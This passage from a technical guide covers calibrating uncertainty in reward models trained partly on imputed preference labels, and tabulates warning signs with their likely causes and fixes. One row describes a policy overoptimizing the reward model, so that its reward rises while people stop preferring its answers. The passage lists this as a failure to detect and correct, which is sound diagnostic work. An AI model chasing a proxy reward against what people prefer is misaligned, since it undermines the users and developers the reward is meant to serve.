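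The same comparisons show whether the uncertainty estimate responds to the shift. If the error is larger on the policy's answers than on ordinary pairs, the uncertainty estimate should be larger too. If it isn't, imputed labels on similar answers may have shrunk it. Developers should repeat the check during training, because quality can collapse late, as it did under plain training in the experiments by Ono and colleagues.

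### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden human labels contradict the imputer on one kind of prompt | a biased judge, or too few human labels of that kind | correcting the judge against human labels |
| Redrawn labels don't reproduce a pattern in the human ones | the imputer ignores a feature | the imputer's inputs |
| The most confident predictions fail far more often than stated | rounding or a confidence threshold | drawing labels or using soft ones |
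| Calibration is good on imputed labels and poor on human ones | the reward model has learned the imputer's errors | the choice of test labels, then the judge correction |
| Stated uncertainty falls as imputed labels are added, but the error doesn't | imputed labels count as evidence | several label sets, or curvature from the human pairs only |
| Ensemble members agree, but refits on fresh human samples differ | all members share one set of imputed labels | a new label set for each member |
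| Two annotators agree more or less often than the stated variance implies | the model confuses disagreement with ignorance | repeated annotations |
| The policy's reward rises, but people stop preferring its answers | overoptimization on unfamiliar answers | the penalty for uncertainty, and human labels on the policy's own answers |
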